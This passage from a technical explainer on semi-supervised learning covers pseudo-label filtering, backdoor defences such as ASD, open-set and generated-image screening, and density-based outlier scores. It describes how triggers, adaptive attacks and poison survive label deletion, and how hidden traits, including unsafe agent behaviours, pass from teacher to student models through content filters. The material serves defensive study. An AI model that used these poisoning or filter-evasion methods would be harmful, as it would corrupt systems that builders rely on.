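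Across five methods and six settings, the correction reduced the error rate every time, by 1.5 points on average, although many of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. With RegMixMatch, a recent relative of FixMatch, and 100 labels on CIFAR-100, the second network reduced the error rate from 39.6% to 38.0%, but the rate rose to 44.5% when the selected examples kept their original pseudo-labels instead of corrected ones. The check treats confident pseudo-labels as correct, so it can't catch confident mistakes.

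All of this evidence is experimental. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) still describes the theoretical case for thresholds as heuristic.

### Thresholds that adapt to each class

A single threshold favours classes that the model finds easy. It soon becomes confident about those and trains on many of their examples, while the hard classes contribute almost nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, lower the threshold for classes that lag behind. They first count the confident predictions in each class:

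σ(*c*) = number of unlabelled examples whose most recent prediction above τ was class *c*.

They turn the count into a score between 0 and 1, and the score into a threshold:

β(*c*) = σ(*c*) / max(largest σ, number of examples not yet used)

*T*(*c*) = τ × β(*c*) / (2 − β(*c*)).

A class's threshold can fall far below 0.95. If the leading class has 4,000 confident examples, the deer class has 2,000, and fewer than 4,000 examples remain unused, then β is 0.5 for deer and the threshold is 0.95 × 0.5/1.5, or about 0.32. The model can then label an image as a deer and train on it even though it gives the other nine classes a combined probability of 0.68.

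At the start, every threshold is close to zero because almost no examples have been used, so nearly the whole pool enters training. The thresholds rise towards 0.95 as the model improves. Starting with such low thresholds fits poorly with the finding in *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) that better pseudo-labels in the first stage of training improve the final model. Zhang and colleagues report that a lower limit of 0.5 on the thresholds helped slightly, but they left it out to avoid adding another setting to tune.

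FlexMatch learns much faster than FixMatch. After 200,000 steps on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 94.3% and that of FixMatch was 56.4%, because FixMatch had hardly learned half of the classes. The final error rates were closer, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, reversed the order:

| Dataset and number of labels | FixMatch error | FlexMatch error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.5% | 5.0% |
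| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.4% | 39.9% |
| STL-10, 40 | 36.0% | 29.2% |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 2.0% | 6.7% |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which a builder could not identify without a large labelled test set. The median of the last 20 checkpoints ranked the results in the same order on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, 8.0% against 5.2%.

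Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on SVHN to its unequal class sizes. A rare digit can never have as many confident examples as a common one, so its threshold stays low, as if the digit were hard to learn, and noisy labels keep passing it even after the model has learned the digit well. Scraped pools are seldom balanced, so this failure matters in practice. The count also includes confident mistakes. If the model confidently labels deer as horses, "horse" appears well learned and the threshold for "deer" falls.

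Other methods change the threshold over time. *Self Adaptive Threshold Pseudo-labeling and Unreliable Sample Contrastive Loss* (2024) describes Dash as raising one threshold for all classes as training proceeds, and *MTSSL* (2026) lists several methods that also start with a low threshold. The benefit of adaptive thresholds seems to depend on how scarce labels are. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues that started from pretrained networks, error rates on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels were 31.6% for FixMatch, 27.1% for FlexMatch and 21.4% for FreeMatch. On STL-10 with 100 labels, all three had error rates between 6.0% and 6.6%, and FixMatch had the lowest.

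### Agreement between copies or networks

Confidence comes from one prediction. Another kind of filter makes several predictions and keeps the label if they agree. *Barely-Supervised Learning* applies this to altered copies of an image. If the model assigns a share *m* of *N* copies to class *c*, and *m* is close to 1, then the true share over all possible alterations lies between

*m* − 3/*N* and 1

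with about 95% confidence, provided that *N* is at least 30. The filter can require the lower end to clear a chosen level. With 30 copies in full agreement, the lower end is 0.90, and reaching 0.95 takes 60.

*AggMatch* (2022) gets its several guesses by splitting a store of other examples into random subsets and deriving a pseudo-label from each. If *a*(*c*) is the share of guesses for class *c*, the confidence is

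exp(Σ *a*(*c*) log *a*(*c*)).

This value is 1 if all guesses agree, 0.57 if they split three to one, and 0.5 if they split evenly between two classes. The aim is to recognise good pseudo-labels early in training, when most class probabilities are still too low to pass a fixed threshold. *CoVar* (2026) takes a related approach, combining confidence with a measure of variance.

Agreement between the model's guesses on altered copies of an image is more informative early in training than late. An untrained model's guess changes easily when the image is altered, so a stable guess carries some information. But FixMatch trains the model to give the same answer on altered copies, and in time it will do so even when the answer is wrong. If it labels every copy of a deer as a horse, the wrong label passes the check.

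A similar check uses two networks and keeps a pseudo-label only if both predict the same class. Suppose there are ten classes and each network is wrong on 10% of the images, independently of the other and with its errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. They would agree on about 81% of the images, and only about 0.14% of the agreed labels would be wrong. But networks that train on the same few labels and the same unlabeled pool tend to make the same mistakes, and if they shared all of them, requiring agreement would remove none. Different random starting points keep the networks different early in training, but they grow more alike if each trains on the other's labels.

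For text, a language model can generate the pseudo-labels, so the classifier's early mistakes cannot feed back into them. This removes the main cause of confirmation bias. However, a systematic error by the language model, such as labeling every sarcastic review as positive, affects the whole pool from the start. A classifier trained on those labels learns to repeat the error with high confidence, so neither its confidence nor its agreement with the language model would reveal the problem. Comparing the language model with a classifier trained only on the human labels would be a fairer test.

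### Checking a pseudo-label against its neighbours

Self-training is the older form of pseudo-labelling, in which a classifier labels part of the pool, retrains with those labels and repeats. The choice of examples matters because, as the *Self-Training* survey notes, labelling the entire pool in the first round would just reproduce the initial classifier. Some versions select the examples labelled with the most confidence, starting with a set proportion and increasing it each round. Others add a check that does not use the classifier's confidence.

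SETRED, a method from 2005, links each newly labelled example to its neighbours and adds up the weights of the links to neighbours with a different label:

*J* = Σ *w*ⱼ × [neighbour *j* has a different label].

The method compares *J* with its expected value under random labelling. If *q* is the share of examples in the pseudo-label's class, that expected value is (1 − *q*)Σ*w*ⱼ, and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*)Σ*w*ⱼ². The method keeps the pseudo-label only if *J* is significantly below the expected value.

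The test is much weaker with many classes. Suppose it uses ten equally weighted neighbours and a 5% significance level. With two equally common classes, random labelling would produce five disagreements on average, and an example passes if at most two neighbours disagree. With ten equally common classes, the average is nine, and an example passes with as many as seven disagreements. A wrong pseudo-label can therefore pass if only three neighbours share it. Passing shows that a label is better than random, not that it is correct. With many classes, it is better to require a majority of neighbours to agree, as in the neighbour voting described for supplied labels.

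In the first rounds, most neighbours with labels come from the labelled set, so the check has a sound basis but often too few neighbours. Later there are plenty of neighbours, but most of their labels are the classifier's earlier guesses. If the classifier has mislabelled an entire cluster, every example in it has neighbours with the same wrong label, so the check misses the error. As with supplied labels, the embeddings should come from a network that has not trained on the labels being checked.

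### Deleting suspect labels and keeping the examples

Semi-supervised learning can also repair labelled data. The builder deletes the labels that look wrong and treats those examples as unlabelled, so the model can still learn from the images. This is useful when much of the data has labels of doubtful origin, such as tags scraped along with the photographs.

DivideMix, published in 2020, made the idea widely known. It trains two networks on all the labels for a short time and then records the loss of every example. Networks usually learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so the losses tend to form a low group and a high group. DivideMix fits a mixture of two bell curves to them and computes

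*w*ᵢ = probability that the loss of example *i* belongs to the curve with the lower mean.

An example keeps its label if *w*ᵢ exceeds a threshold, and otherwise it is treated as unlabelled. Each network trains on the split made by the other, which slows confirmation bias.

The method suits accidental errors, but a backdoor can reverse the signal. A trigger is easy to learn, so poisoned examples often reach a low loss sooner than clean ones. One defence, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), looks for poison among the examples with the lowest losses early in training.

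*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* introduced the adaptive splitting defence (ASD) in 2023. ASD makes loss usable again by training only on labels it has already selected. It starts with ten clean images per class and treats the rest of the data as unlabelled. The classifier then trains with MixMatch, a predecessor of FixMatch, while the set of trusted labels grows in three stages. On CIFAR-10, the stages end after 60, 90 and 120 passes over the data.

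1. Add the examples with the lowest loss in each class, a few more every few passes. Choosing within classes keeps the small trusted set balanced.
2. Choose the examples with the lowest loss from the whole dataset, regardless of class. The mislabelled poison is all in the target class, so a fixed quota for that class would draw it in.
3. Add clean examples that are hard to learn. Their loss is as high as that of the poison, so ASD makes a temporary copy of the model, trains it for one pass on all the original labels, and computes the fall in loss for each example: loss before − loss after. Poisoned examples fall quickly because the trigger is easy to learn, while hard clean ones fall slowly. ASD adds those with the smallest fall and discards the copy.

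In its third and last stage, ASD repeats the split at every pass, so an example it once trusted can later lose its label. Without this stage, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only about 80%.

The experiments used six backdoor attacks. Five mislabelled 5% of the training data, and one placed its trigger on a quarter of the target class without changing labels. The table gives averages on CIFAR-10. DBD is an earlier defence that first learns embeddings without labels, then trains the final layer on all the labels, and only then deletes the suspect ones.

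| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 99.4% |
| ABL | 88.7% | 2.1% |
| DBD | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| ASD | 93.3% | 1.1% |

ASD did about as well on traffic signs and on a 30-class part of ImageNet, with average attack success rates of 0.1% and 0.3%. On CIFAR-10 it took about three times as long as ABL and a fifth as long as DBD. Its accuracy on clean data was 93.8%, so using it when there is no attack lowers accuracy only slightly.

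The defence depends heavily on its 100 starting images. With three poisoned images among them, attack success stayed below 5%, but with four it jumped to 99.9% for one attack and 98.9% for another. When the defence started with only one clean image per class, attack success exceeded 99% for two of four attacks. With five per class, one attack reached 10.4%, and a labelled set of 40 would be smaller than that five-per-class set. When no clean images from the dataset were available, 100 ImageNet images worked as a substitute after some extra training, keeping attack success at or below 3.5%.

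### Whether the attacker's label comes back

Deleting labels may not remove the poison, because the model then has to guess new labels. If it confidently guesses the attacker's label for a poisoned example, that example returns to training with that label as its pseudo-label.

If a poisoned image is mislabelled and the model has not yet learned the backdoor, deleting the label is better than deleting the image. Suppose an attacker stamps a trigger on a truck and labels it "deer". After ASD deletes the label, a model trained on clean examples will probably recognise a truck, and training on that guess teaches it to ignore the trigger.

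The objection holds once the model has learned the backdoor. The model then labels images containing the trigger "deer" with high confidence, and training on those labels strengthens the association. The four poisoned starting images probably did their damage this way. DBD failed similarly against an attack whose trigger varies from image to image. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, which the ASD paper attributes to the step in which DBD trains its final layer on all the labels. The semi-supervised training that followed did not remove the backdoor.

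The ASD paper also tested the objection with an adaptive attack. The attacker designed a trigger that moves poisoned images close to the target class in embedding space, so that the model would guess the target class after ASD had deleted the label. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time without a defence and 1.5% of the time against ASD. The rate against ASD was probably low because the attacker optimised the trigger on a separate clean model, and it did not carry over well to the changing model inside ASD. An attacker who simulated the whole defence might do better.

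Poison that truly belongs to the target class is harder to filter, because deleting the label of a deer with a trigger achieves nothing if the model recognises the deer and guesses the same label. ASD still reduced the success rate of the one such attack tested to 0.9%, but that attack used a small patch in the corner of the image, which MixMatch's blending and alteration of images may have disrupted. The attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues spreads a repetitive pattern across the whole image, chosen to survive heavy alteration. It succeeded more than 80% of the time in most of their tests on semi-supervised classifiers, with poison making up 0.2% of the training data. Their attacker adds the images directly to the unlabelled pool, so there is no supplied label to delete.

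## Screening out examples of other classes and generated images

A classifier trained to recognise horses and deer but not camels may confidently label some camels as horses, and a confidence threshold won't remove them. Open-set semi-supervised learning methods try to detect images from such unknown classes in the unlabelled data, then exclude them or give them less weight. Generated images need a different approach, because the label "horse" may well be correct for a generated image of a horse.

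### What unknown classes do to training

Once a classifier trains on a camel labelled as a horse, it tends to keep classifying it as a horse because of confirmation bias. Which wrong class an image gets depends partly on the other unlabelled images. *Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim et al., 2025) trained several FixMatch models from the same starting weights and the same labelled set, but gave each a different set of 20,000 unlabelled images, half from unknown classes. The models largely agreed about images of known classes and disagreed much more about images of unknown classes, which have no examples in the labelled set.

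Unknown classes in the unlabelled pool harm some methods more than others. In 2023, Wang, Qiao and colleagues compared classifiers at different shares of unknown classes in *Out-of-Distributed Semantic Pruning for Robust Semi-Supervised Learning*. On MNIST, with ten labelled images for each of six known digits, training on the labelled set alone gave 93.2% accuracy. An older pseudo-labelling method reached 90.0% when 30% of the pool showed unknown digits and 86.0% when 60% did, so using the pool was worse than ignoring it. FixMatch did better on CIFAR-100 with 50 known classes, scoring 65.9% and 65.2% at the same two shares, against 58.6% for the labelled set alone.

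Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, examined how different images update the network. Images of unknown classes mostly pushed it in directions unrelated to the direction set by the labels. These updates amount to random noise and do harm mainly in large quantities. Difficult images of known classes that got a wrong label often pushed the network in the opposite direction to the labels. If horses are a known class and camels are not, a method that trains on difficult horses as "unknown" may therefore do more damage than training on camels as horses.

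### How open-set methods score an image

OpenMatch, an established open-set method, adds a yes-or-no detector for each known class. Bae, Kim and Do (2025), in *CaliMatch*, use such detectors together with the ordinary classifier. If *p*(*k*) is the classifier's probability for class *k*, and *q*(*k*) is the probability from the detector for class *k*, their score is

*s* = Σ *p*(*k*) × *q*(*k*).

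An image enters training only if *s* is above 0.5 and the highest *p*(*k*) is above 0.95. Suppose the classifier gives an image of a camel a 0.97 probability of being a horse, and the horse detector gives it 0.30. If the other classes add almost nothing, *s* is about 0.29, and the rule rejects the image despite the classifier's high confidence. But if the detector is overconfident and gives 0.60, *s* is about 0.58 and the rule accepts the image.

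CaliMatch is designed to correct this overconfidence during training. It groups labelled validation images by confidence and measures the classifier's accuracy on each group. If the classifier is right on only 80% of images with a confidence between 0.9 and 1, a labelled training image in that range gets a target of 0.8 for its class instead of 1. CaliMatch adjusts the detectors' targets in the same way. The method needs a validation set large enough to measure accuracy in every group, which someone with only 40 labels doesn't have.

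Kong and colleagues score each example in the pool by how closely ten output layers, or heads, attached to one network agree on it. They train the heads to fit the labels while making their predictions on the pool as independent of one another as possible. For each pair of heads, they sum the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities to get a distance *d*, and then average exp(−*d*) over all pairs. The score is 1 when all the heads agree fully. If two heads are certain of different classes, their distance is 2 and exp(−*d*) is about 0.14.

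Kong and colleagues then rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and choose the cut-off τ that best divides them into two groups. Images above τ keep their full weight, and the rest get a weight of (score/τ)^1.5, so an image at half the cut-off still counts for about a third as much. They chose down-weighting because they found that rejecting too many images does more harm than letting in some from unknown classes. Adding down-weighting to the rest of their method raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 82.3% to 84.4% on ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet.

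### Semantic pruning

Screening acts on whole images, but unknown classes can also affect how the network represents the known ones. Wang, Qiao and colleagues give the example of a network that took a butterfly for a beetle after training on a pool with orchids in it, because it paid too much attention to the flowers in the background. Their method, semantic pruning, builds on an earlier open-set method called Trash to Treasure (T2T) and works as follows:

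1. Train the network on the labelled set, and also to recognise by how many quarter turns an unlabelled image is rotated, which requires no class labels. Train a detector for unknown classes and split the pool with it.
2. For each known class, store the flagged images that the classifier would put in that class with a probability below 0.2.
3. Pair each image that the classifier recognises with a probability above 0.8 with a random stored image from the same class.
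4. If *z* is the embedding of the recognised image and *o* that of the stored one, remove most of the part of *z* that points along *o*: *z*′ = *z* − 0.8 × (*z*·*o* / *o*·*o*) × *o*.
5. Train the classifier to make the same prediction from *z*′ as from *z*.

With *z* = (3, 4) and *o* = (1, 0), the part along *o* is (3, 0), and *z*′ is (0.6, 4). The cosine similarity between the two images falls from 0.60 to 0.15. If the classifier can still recognise the butterfly from *z*′, it does not depend on what the butterfly shares with the orchid.

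When unknown classes made up 60% of the pool, pruning raised T2T's accuracy from 35.0% to 52.1% on TinyImageNet, which has 100 known classes in this test, and from 68.2% to 70.9% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 88.2%. Wang, Qiao and colleagues suggest that this is because known and unknown classes overlap less on easy datasets. The rule in step 2 may also contribute. With six known classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.167, so only images with nearly equal probabilities for every class can fall below the limit of 0.2.

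Accurate screening probably contributed little to the large gain on TinyImageNet. The detector's AUROC there was 0.544 with pruning and 0.405 without it, where 0.5 is chance. The evidence for careful pairing is mixed. On TinyImageNet, pairing images within a class gave 52.1%, against 46.5% for random pairing, but on CIFAR-100 random pairing did better, with 70.5% against 69.1%. (The paper's main comparison reports 70.9% for the same full method.) Training the classifier to cope with a partly erased embedding may help regardless of what the erased part contains.

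Chen and colleagues apply a similar projection to gradients, which determine how each training step changes the network's weights. They compute one gradient from the labelled images, *g*ₗ, and one from the pool, *g*ᵤ. If *g*ᵤ·*g*ₗ is negative, the pool is working against the labels, and they replace *g*ᵤ with

*g*ᵤ − (*g*ᵤ·*g*ₗ / *g*ₗ·*g*ₗ) × *g*ₗ.

If *g*ₗ = (1, 0) and *g*ᵤ = (−2, 3), the pool's gradient becomes (0, 3), which removes only the part that opposes the labelled gradient. The method works without identifying which images belong to unknown classes. Chen and colleagues report that it improved existing open-set methods in most settings. However, it assumes that the labelled set is correct, and with 40 labels a single wrong one could noticeably change which updates count as harmful.

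### Screening compared with plain FixMatch

Kong and colleagues ran many of these methods on the same data splits with the same network. The table gives accuracy on the known classes, of which there are six in CIFAR-10, 50 in CIFAR-100 and 20 in ImageNet-30.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 labels per class | CIFAR-10, 25 per class | CIFAR-100, 5 per class | CIFAR-100, 25 per class | ImageNet-30, 1% labelled |
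|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled set only | 26.8% | 34.5% | 23.5% | 45.1% | 30.1% |
| FixMatch | 85.6% | 92.4% | 50.4% | 69.9% | 72.7% |
| OpenMatch | 47.3% | 61.8% | 52.4% | 68.0% | 55.8% |
| Semantic pruning | 68.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 67.5% | 78.1% |
| IOMatch | 90.1% | 93.4% | 56.5% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Diversify and Conquer | 89.7% | 93.3% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 84.4% |

FixMatch, which does no screening beyond its confidence threshold, beats OpenMatch in four of the five columns and semantic pruning in three. Kong and colleagues attribute this to over-rejection. A detector trained on very few labels makes uncertain predictions for nearly every image, so it rejects most of the pool, including images of known classes. IOMatch avoids much of this by training on the suspected unknown images as one additional class. The original tests of semantic pruning used 400 labels per class on CIFAR-10,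 which may partly explain its poor results here. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, made the pool more realistic by also giving it unequal class sizes. They tested thirteen earlier methods, including CaliMatch and the one by Chen and colleagues. Among these, FixMatch did best on CIFAR-100 with ten labels per class, at 39.4%, and FreeMatch did best on ImageNet-100 with 25 labels per class, at 36.3%. Neither method screens for unknown classes. CaliMatch, which was not designed for unequal class sizes, reached only 15.2% on ImageNet-100 with ten labels per class.

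Yuan and colleagues' own method did better, with 42.7% and 36.8% in the two settings where FixMatch and FreeMatch had led. It arranges the known classes around a central point in embedding space and pulls the most uncertain tenth of each batch towards that point. This step, which handles unknown classes, added about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, so much of the improvement came from handling unequal classes. Fixing the proportion at a tenth is also a weakness, because the method treats that many images as unknown even if the pool contains none.

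An open-set screen is therefore worth keeping only if it does better than plain FixMatch or FreeMatch, so it makes sense to train one of those first. When labels are few, reducing the weight of suspect images is safer than removing them.

### Generated images in the pool

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *From Obstacles to Resources*, built the Real-Synthetic Hybrid benchmark to measure how generated images affect semi-supervised learning. A web search for pictures of airplanes will also return pictures generated from prompts about airplanes. To imitate this, they had a language model, T5, write 200 prompts for each class from the class name. They gave the prompts to three image generators, GLIDE, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL-Lightning, which contributed equal numbers of images. Some of the images had little to do with the intended class.

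For a class with *N* real unlabelled images, the benchmark adds α × *N* generated ones. With α at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, generated images make up 23%, 33% and 50% of the pool. Each cell below gives accuracy with the generated images, then accuracy after Wang, Mao and colleagues removed them by hand. The CIFAR runs used 25 labels per class, and the TinyImageNet runs used labels for 10% of the images.

| Dataset and method | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
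|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 95.12 / 94.96 | 94.80 / 94.97 | 92.86 / 94.75 |
| CIFAR-10, FlexMatch | 94.63 / 94.64 | 94.86 / 94.78 | 93.82 / 94.05 |
| CIFAR-10, SoftMatch | 94.29 / 94.98 | 93.87 / 95.01 | 93.63 / 94.75 |
| CIFAR-100, FixMatch | 64.26 / 65.36 | 64.14 / 64.52 | 63.55 / 64.11 |
| CIFAR-100, FlexMatch | 66.16 / 66.00 | 64.57 / 65.58 | 64.22 / 64.67 |
| CIFAR-100, SoftMatch | 66.41 / 66.51 | 66.60 / 66.28 | 65.53 / 65.80 |
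| TinyImageNet, FixMatch | 39.52 / 40.26 | 38.40 / 39.30 | 36.72 / 38.40 |

Generated images reduced accuracy in 17 of the 21 comparisons, including all seven in which they made up half of the pool, but most of the losses were small. According to the benchmark's description, the real images are the same at every α, yet accuracy with these images alone (the second numbers) falls as α rises, by 1.25 points for FixMatch on CIFAR-100. Comparisons between columns are therefore unreliable, and differences of a few tenths of a point within a column mean little.

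The other three methods in the benchmark were designed for unlabelled pools that differ from the labelled set. On CIFAR-10 with α = 1.0, OpenMatch scored 69.3%, while IOMatch and CAFA both scored about 94.4%. Wang, Mao and colleagues count all three as failures, although IOMatch and CAFA beat FixMatch by about 1.5 points in that setting. They did not beat it at α = 0.3, and they stayed slightly below FixMatch's accuracy without the generated images.

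To explain the losses, Wang, Mao and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a FixMatch model for three CIFAR-10 classes. In each class, the generated images were shifted away from the real ones, and some blurred the boundaries between classes. They attributed the shift to differences in style, to images that don't show the intended class, and to differences in content, such as a wheel instead of a whole car. Many other generated images formed clear clusters close to the real images of their class and showed things the real ones did not, so training on them might help. The plots reduce the embeddings to two dimensions, which distorts distances, so they illustrate this explanation but are only a weak test of it.

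### RSMatch

RSMatch, the method that Wang, Mao and colleagues propose, trains a detector for generated images alongside the classifier. Nobody has labelled any of the pool as generated, so the method has to find its own examples. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The classifier guesses a class for each unlabelled image in the batch.
2. For ten randomly chosen classes, the detector picks the image that looks most likely to be generated. RSMatch adds it to a queue for that class, which holds eight images and drops the oldest.
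3. The detector trains on labelled images as examples of "real" and queued images as examples of "generated". It also trains on its own confident guesses about the pool, as FixMatch does.
4. The classifier trains on the pool through two heads that share one encoder, the part of the network that computes embeddings. Images that the detector considers real train the ordinary head, and the others train a second, "dummy" head. Both use pseudo-labels from the ordinary head.

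Generated images can improve the embeddings without directly changing the ordinary head's class boundaries. After training, the builder discards the detector, the queues and the dummy head, so they don't slow the finished classifier.

The first picks must be close to random, since the detector has learned nothing. It can improve because all the labelled images are real, so a trait that only generated images have will appear in the queue and never in the labelled set. But it could also mistake real photographs from an unfamiliar camera for generated images, because they differ from the labelled set too. The queues fill up even if the pool contains no generated images, and the smallest share of generated images in the reported tests was 23%.

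RSMatch achieved the following accuracies with the generated images in the pool. The brackets show the difference from removing those images by hand.

| Dataset and base method | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 95.31 (+0.35) | 95.10 (+0.13) | 94.93 (+0.18) |
| CIFAR-10, FlexMatch | 95.32 (+0.68) | 94.92 (+0.14) | 95.12 (+1.07) |
| CIFAR-10, SoftMatch | 95.05 (+0.07) | 95.24 (+0.23) | 94.80 (+0.05) |
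| CIFAR-100, FixMatch | 65.39 (+0.03) | 65.90 (+1.38) | 65.38 (+1.27) |
| CIFAR-100, FlexMatch | 66.61 (+0.61) | 66.36 (+0.78) | 66.40 (+1.73) |
| CIFAR-100, SoftMatch | 67.52 (+1.01) | 68.03 (+1.75) | 67.31 (+1.51) |
| TinyImageNet, FixMatch | 40.49 (+0.23) | 40.60 (+1.30) | 40.21 (+1.81) |

On the full ImageNet with α = 0.5, FixMatch scored 64.85% with the generated images and 65.29% without them, and RSMatch scored 65.94%.

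Wang, Mao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5.

| Version | Detector accuracy | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch without RSMatch | – | 94.75% |
| One network for both tasks | 65.12% | 92.68% |
| One queue for all classes | 65.48% | 92.46% |
| No dummy head | 95.55% | 94.91% |
| Full RSMatch | 95.11% | 95.08% |

A third of this pool is generated, so labeling every image real would be 67% accurate. The versions with one network or one queue did no better than that, and the classifier performed worse with them than with no filter. With a single queue, a few classes whose generated images are easy to spot crowded out the rest. The full version's 95% accuracy is good, but it doesn't show how many of the mistakes were real photographs labeled as generated.

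### Discarding generated images or using them separately

The version without a dummy head discards the examples the detector flags. This is enough for an easy dataset such as CIFAR-10, where it reaches 94.91% accuracy, compared with 94.97% from removing the generated images by hand. Adding the dummy head improves on the version without it by only 0.17 points.

On the harder datasets, RSMatch usually beat manual removal of the generated images by one to two points when they made up a third or more of the pool. This suggests that the encoder learned something useful from the generated images, although part of the gain could come from the rest of the method. Results without the dummy head would settle the question, but Wang, Mao and colleagues report none for those datasets.

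A builder who suspects tampering should discard the screened-out images and give up the extra point or two of accuracy from training on them. An attacker can make poison with a generative model, and a planted image that trains only the dummy head still changes the encoder that the ordinary head depends on.

### Newer image generators

The newest generator in the benchmark, SDXL-Lightning, dates from 2024, so the 95% detection accuracy is no evidence about current generators. A ready-made detector trained on GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.4 may have learned flaws specific to those models and could miss images without them. RSMatch is less prone to this problem because it trains a new detector on each pool. It still needs some consistent difference between generated and real images, and that difference may shrink as generators improve. Better images might also do less harm, since the harm seems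 to come from the same difference. But even flawless images could still do harm if they mostly show unusual views of a class.

The CIFAR results may overstate the detector's performance for another reason. CIFAR photographs are 32 pixels wide, so the generated images have to be shrunk to match. The detector could have learned to recognize traces of the shrinking that would not appear in a scraped pool.

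Builders can test a detector on their own data. They can generate a few hundred images of their classes with a current model, process them exactly like the rest of the pool, mix them in, and count how many the detector flags. They can also run it on photographs known to be real to find the share of clean images it would remove.

### Traits that pass through a content filter

Research on subliminal learning suggests that removing every generated example whose content looks wrong may not be enough when the examples come from another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues that introduced the term. In that study's best-known experiment, researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter deletes every output that contains anything except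 numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining outputs and often names the cat as its favourite animal.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it with two openly available models but not with a third, Llama 3.1. It depended on the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that many builders train instead of the whole model, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when the test instructions differed from the training ones. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the training instructions and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

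*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues also found a version of the effect in an image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that stood for no digit. A student trained only to copy those three outputs classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% by guessing. In this case the effect did occur when all the weights were trained.

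Data that passes one filter may still be detectable by another test. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student agents picked up traits from a teacher even after its outputs were filtered. A simple classifier that only counted words could still tell the filtered outputs from an ordinary model's without error, partly because the teacher wrote much shorter plans.

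These students learned from a teacher's full text or exact numerical outputs. An ordinary pseudo-label is only a class name, which carries far less information, so a semi-supervised classifier is probably less exposed. The risk is greater for a builder who trains on another model's raw scores or generated text. That builder would benefit from recording which model produced each example, so that all of a model's output can be removed if the model turns out to be untrustworthy.

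## Density-based filtering, step by step

Density-based filtering works directly on an unlabelled pool because it scores each example by local density, which can be measured without knowing the example's class. Local density is usually one divided by the distance from an example to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in embedding space. A low-density filter removes isolated examples, while a high-density filter removes examples that lie closer together than clean data normally does.

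### The procedure

1. Choose a network and compute an embedding for every example.
2. Find the *k* nearest neighbours of each embedding and compute its local density.
3. Set a cut-off, either as a fixed density or as a share of the data to flag.
4. Act on the flagged examples, usually by removing them.
5. Retrain the classifier on what is left. If the classifier had already trained on the flagged examples, it should start again from scratch, because deleting an example doesn't undo what the network learned from it.

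In a small example with one number per embedding, all the values are clean. One group is 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, another is 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4, and there is a rare value at 2.0. With *k* = 2, the distance to the second-nearest neighbour is 0.1 or 0.2 for every value in the two groups. The rare value's nearest neighbours are the values 0.4 and 0.3, so its distance is 1.7. A low-density filter that removes everything with a distance above 0.5 therefore removes only the rare value. A high-density filter that removes everything with a distance below 0.15 removes the middle three values of each group, which are the most typical examples in the data. Both filters remove only clean examples, and the low-density filter poses the same risk to rare groups in real data.

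### The density formulas

An example *x* has local density 1/*d*ₖ(*x*), where *d*ₖ(*x*) is the distance from *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. A single cut-off for the whole dataset works poorly when some clusters are naturally looser than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. If the stray point is closer to the tight cluster than the loose points are to one another, no cut-off on distance can flag it without also flagging points in the loose cluster.

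Their local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around an example with the density around its neighbours. It takes three steps:

reach(*x*, *o*) = max(*d*ₖ(*o*), distance from *x* to *o*)

lrd(*x*) = 1 / (average of reach(*x*, *o*) over the *k* nearest neighbours *o* of *x*)

LOF(*x*) = (average of lrd(*o*) over the same neighbours) / lrd(*x*).

The first step replaces very short distances with *d*ₖ(*o*), which reduces random variation in the distances between nearby points. The second computes a smoothed density, called the local reachability density. The third gives a score of about 1 to an example as crowded as its neighbours and a higher score to a more isolated one.

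In the eleven-value example, the neighbours of 2.0 are at distances of 1.6 and 1.7, so its lrd is 1/1.65, or about 0.61. Both neighbours have an lrd of 1/0.15, or about 6.67, so the LOF of 2.0 is 11. The other ten values score between 0.67 and 1.25.

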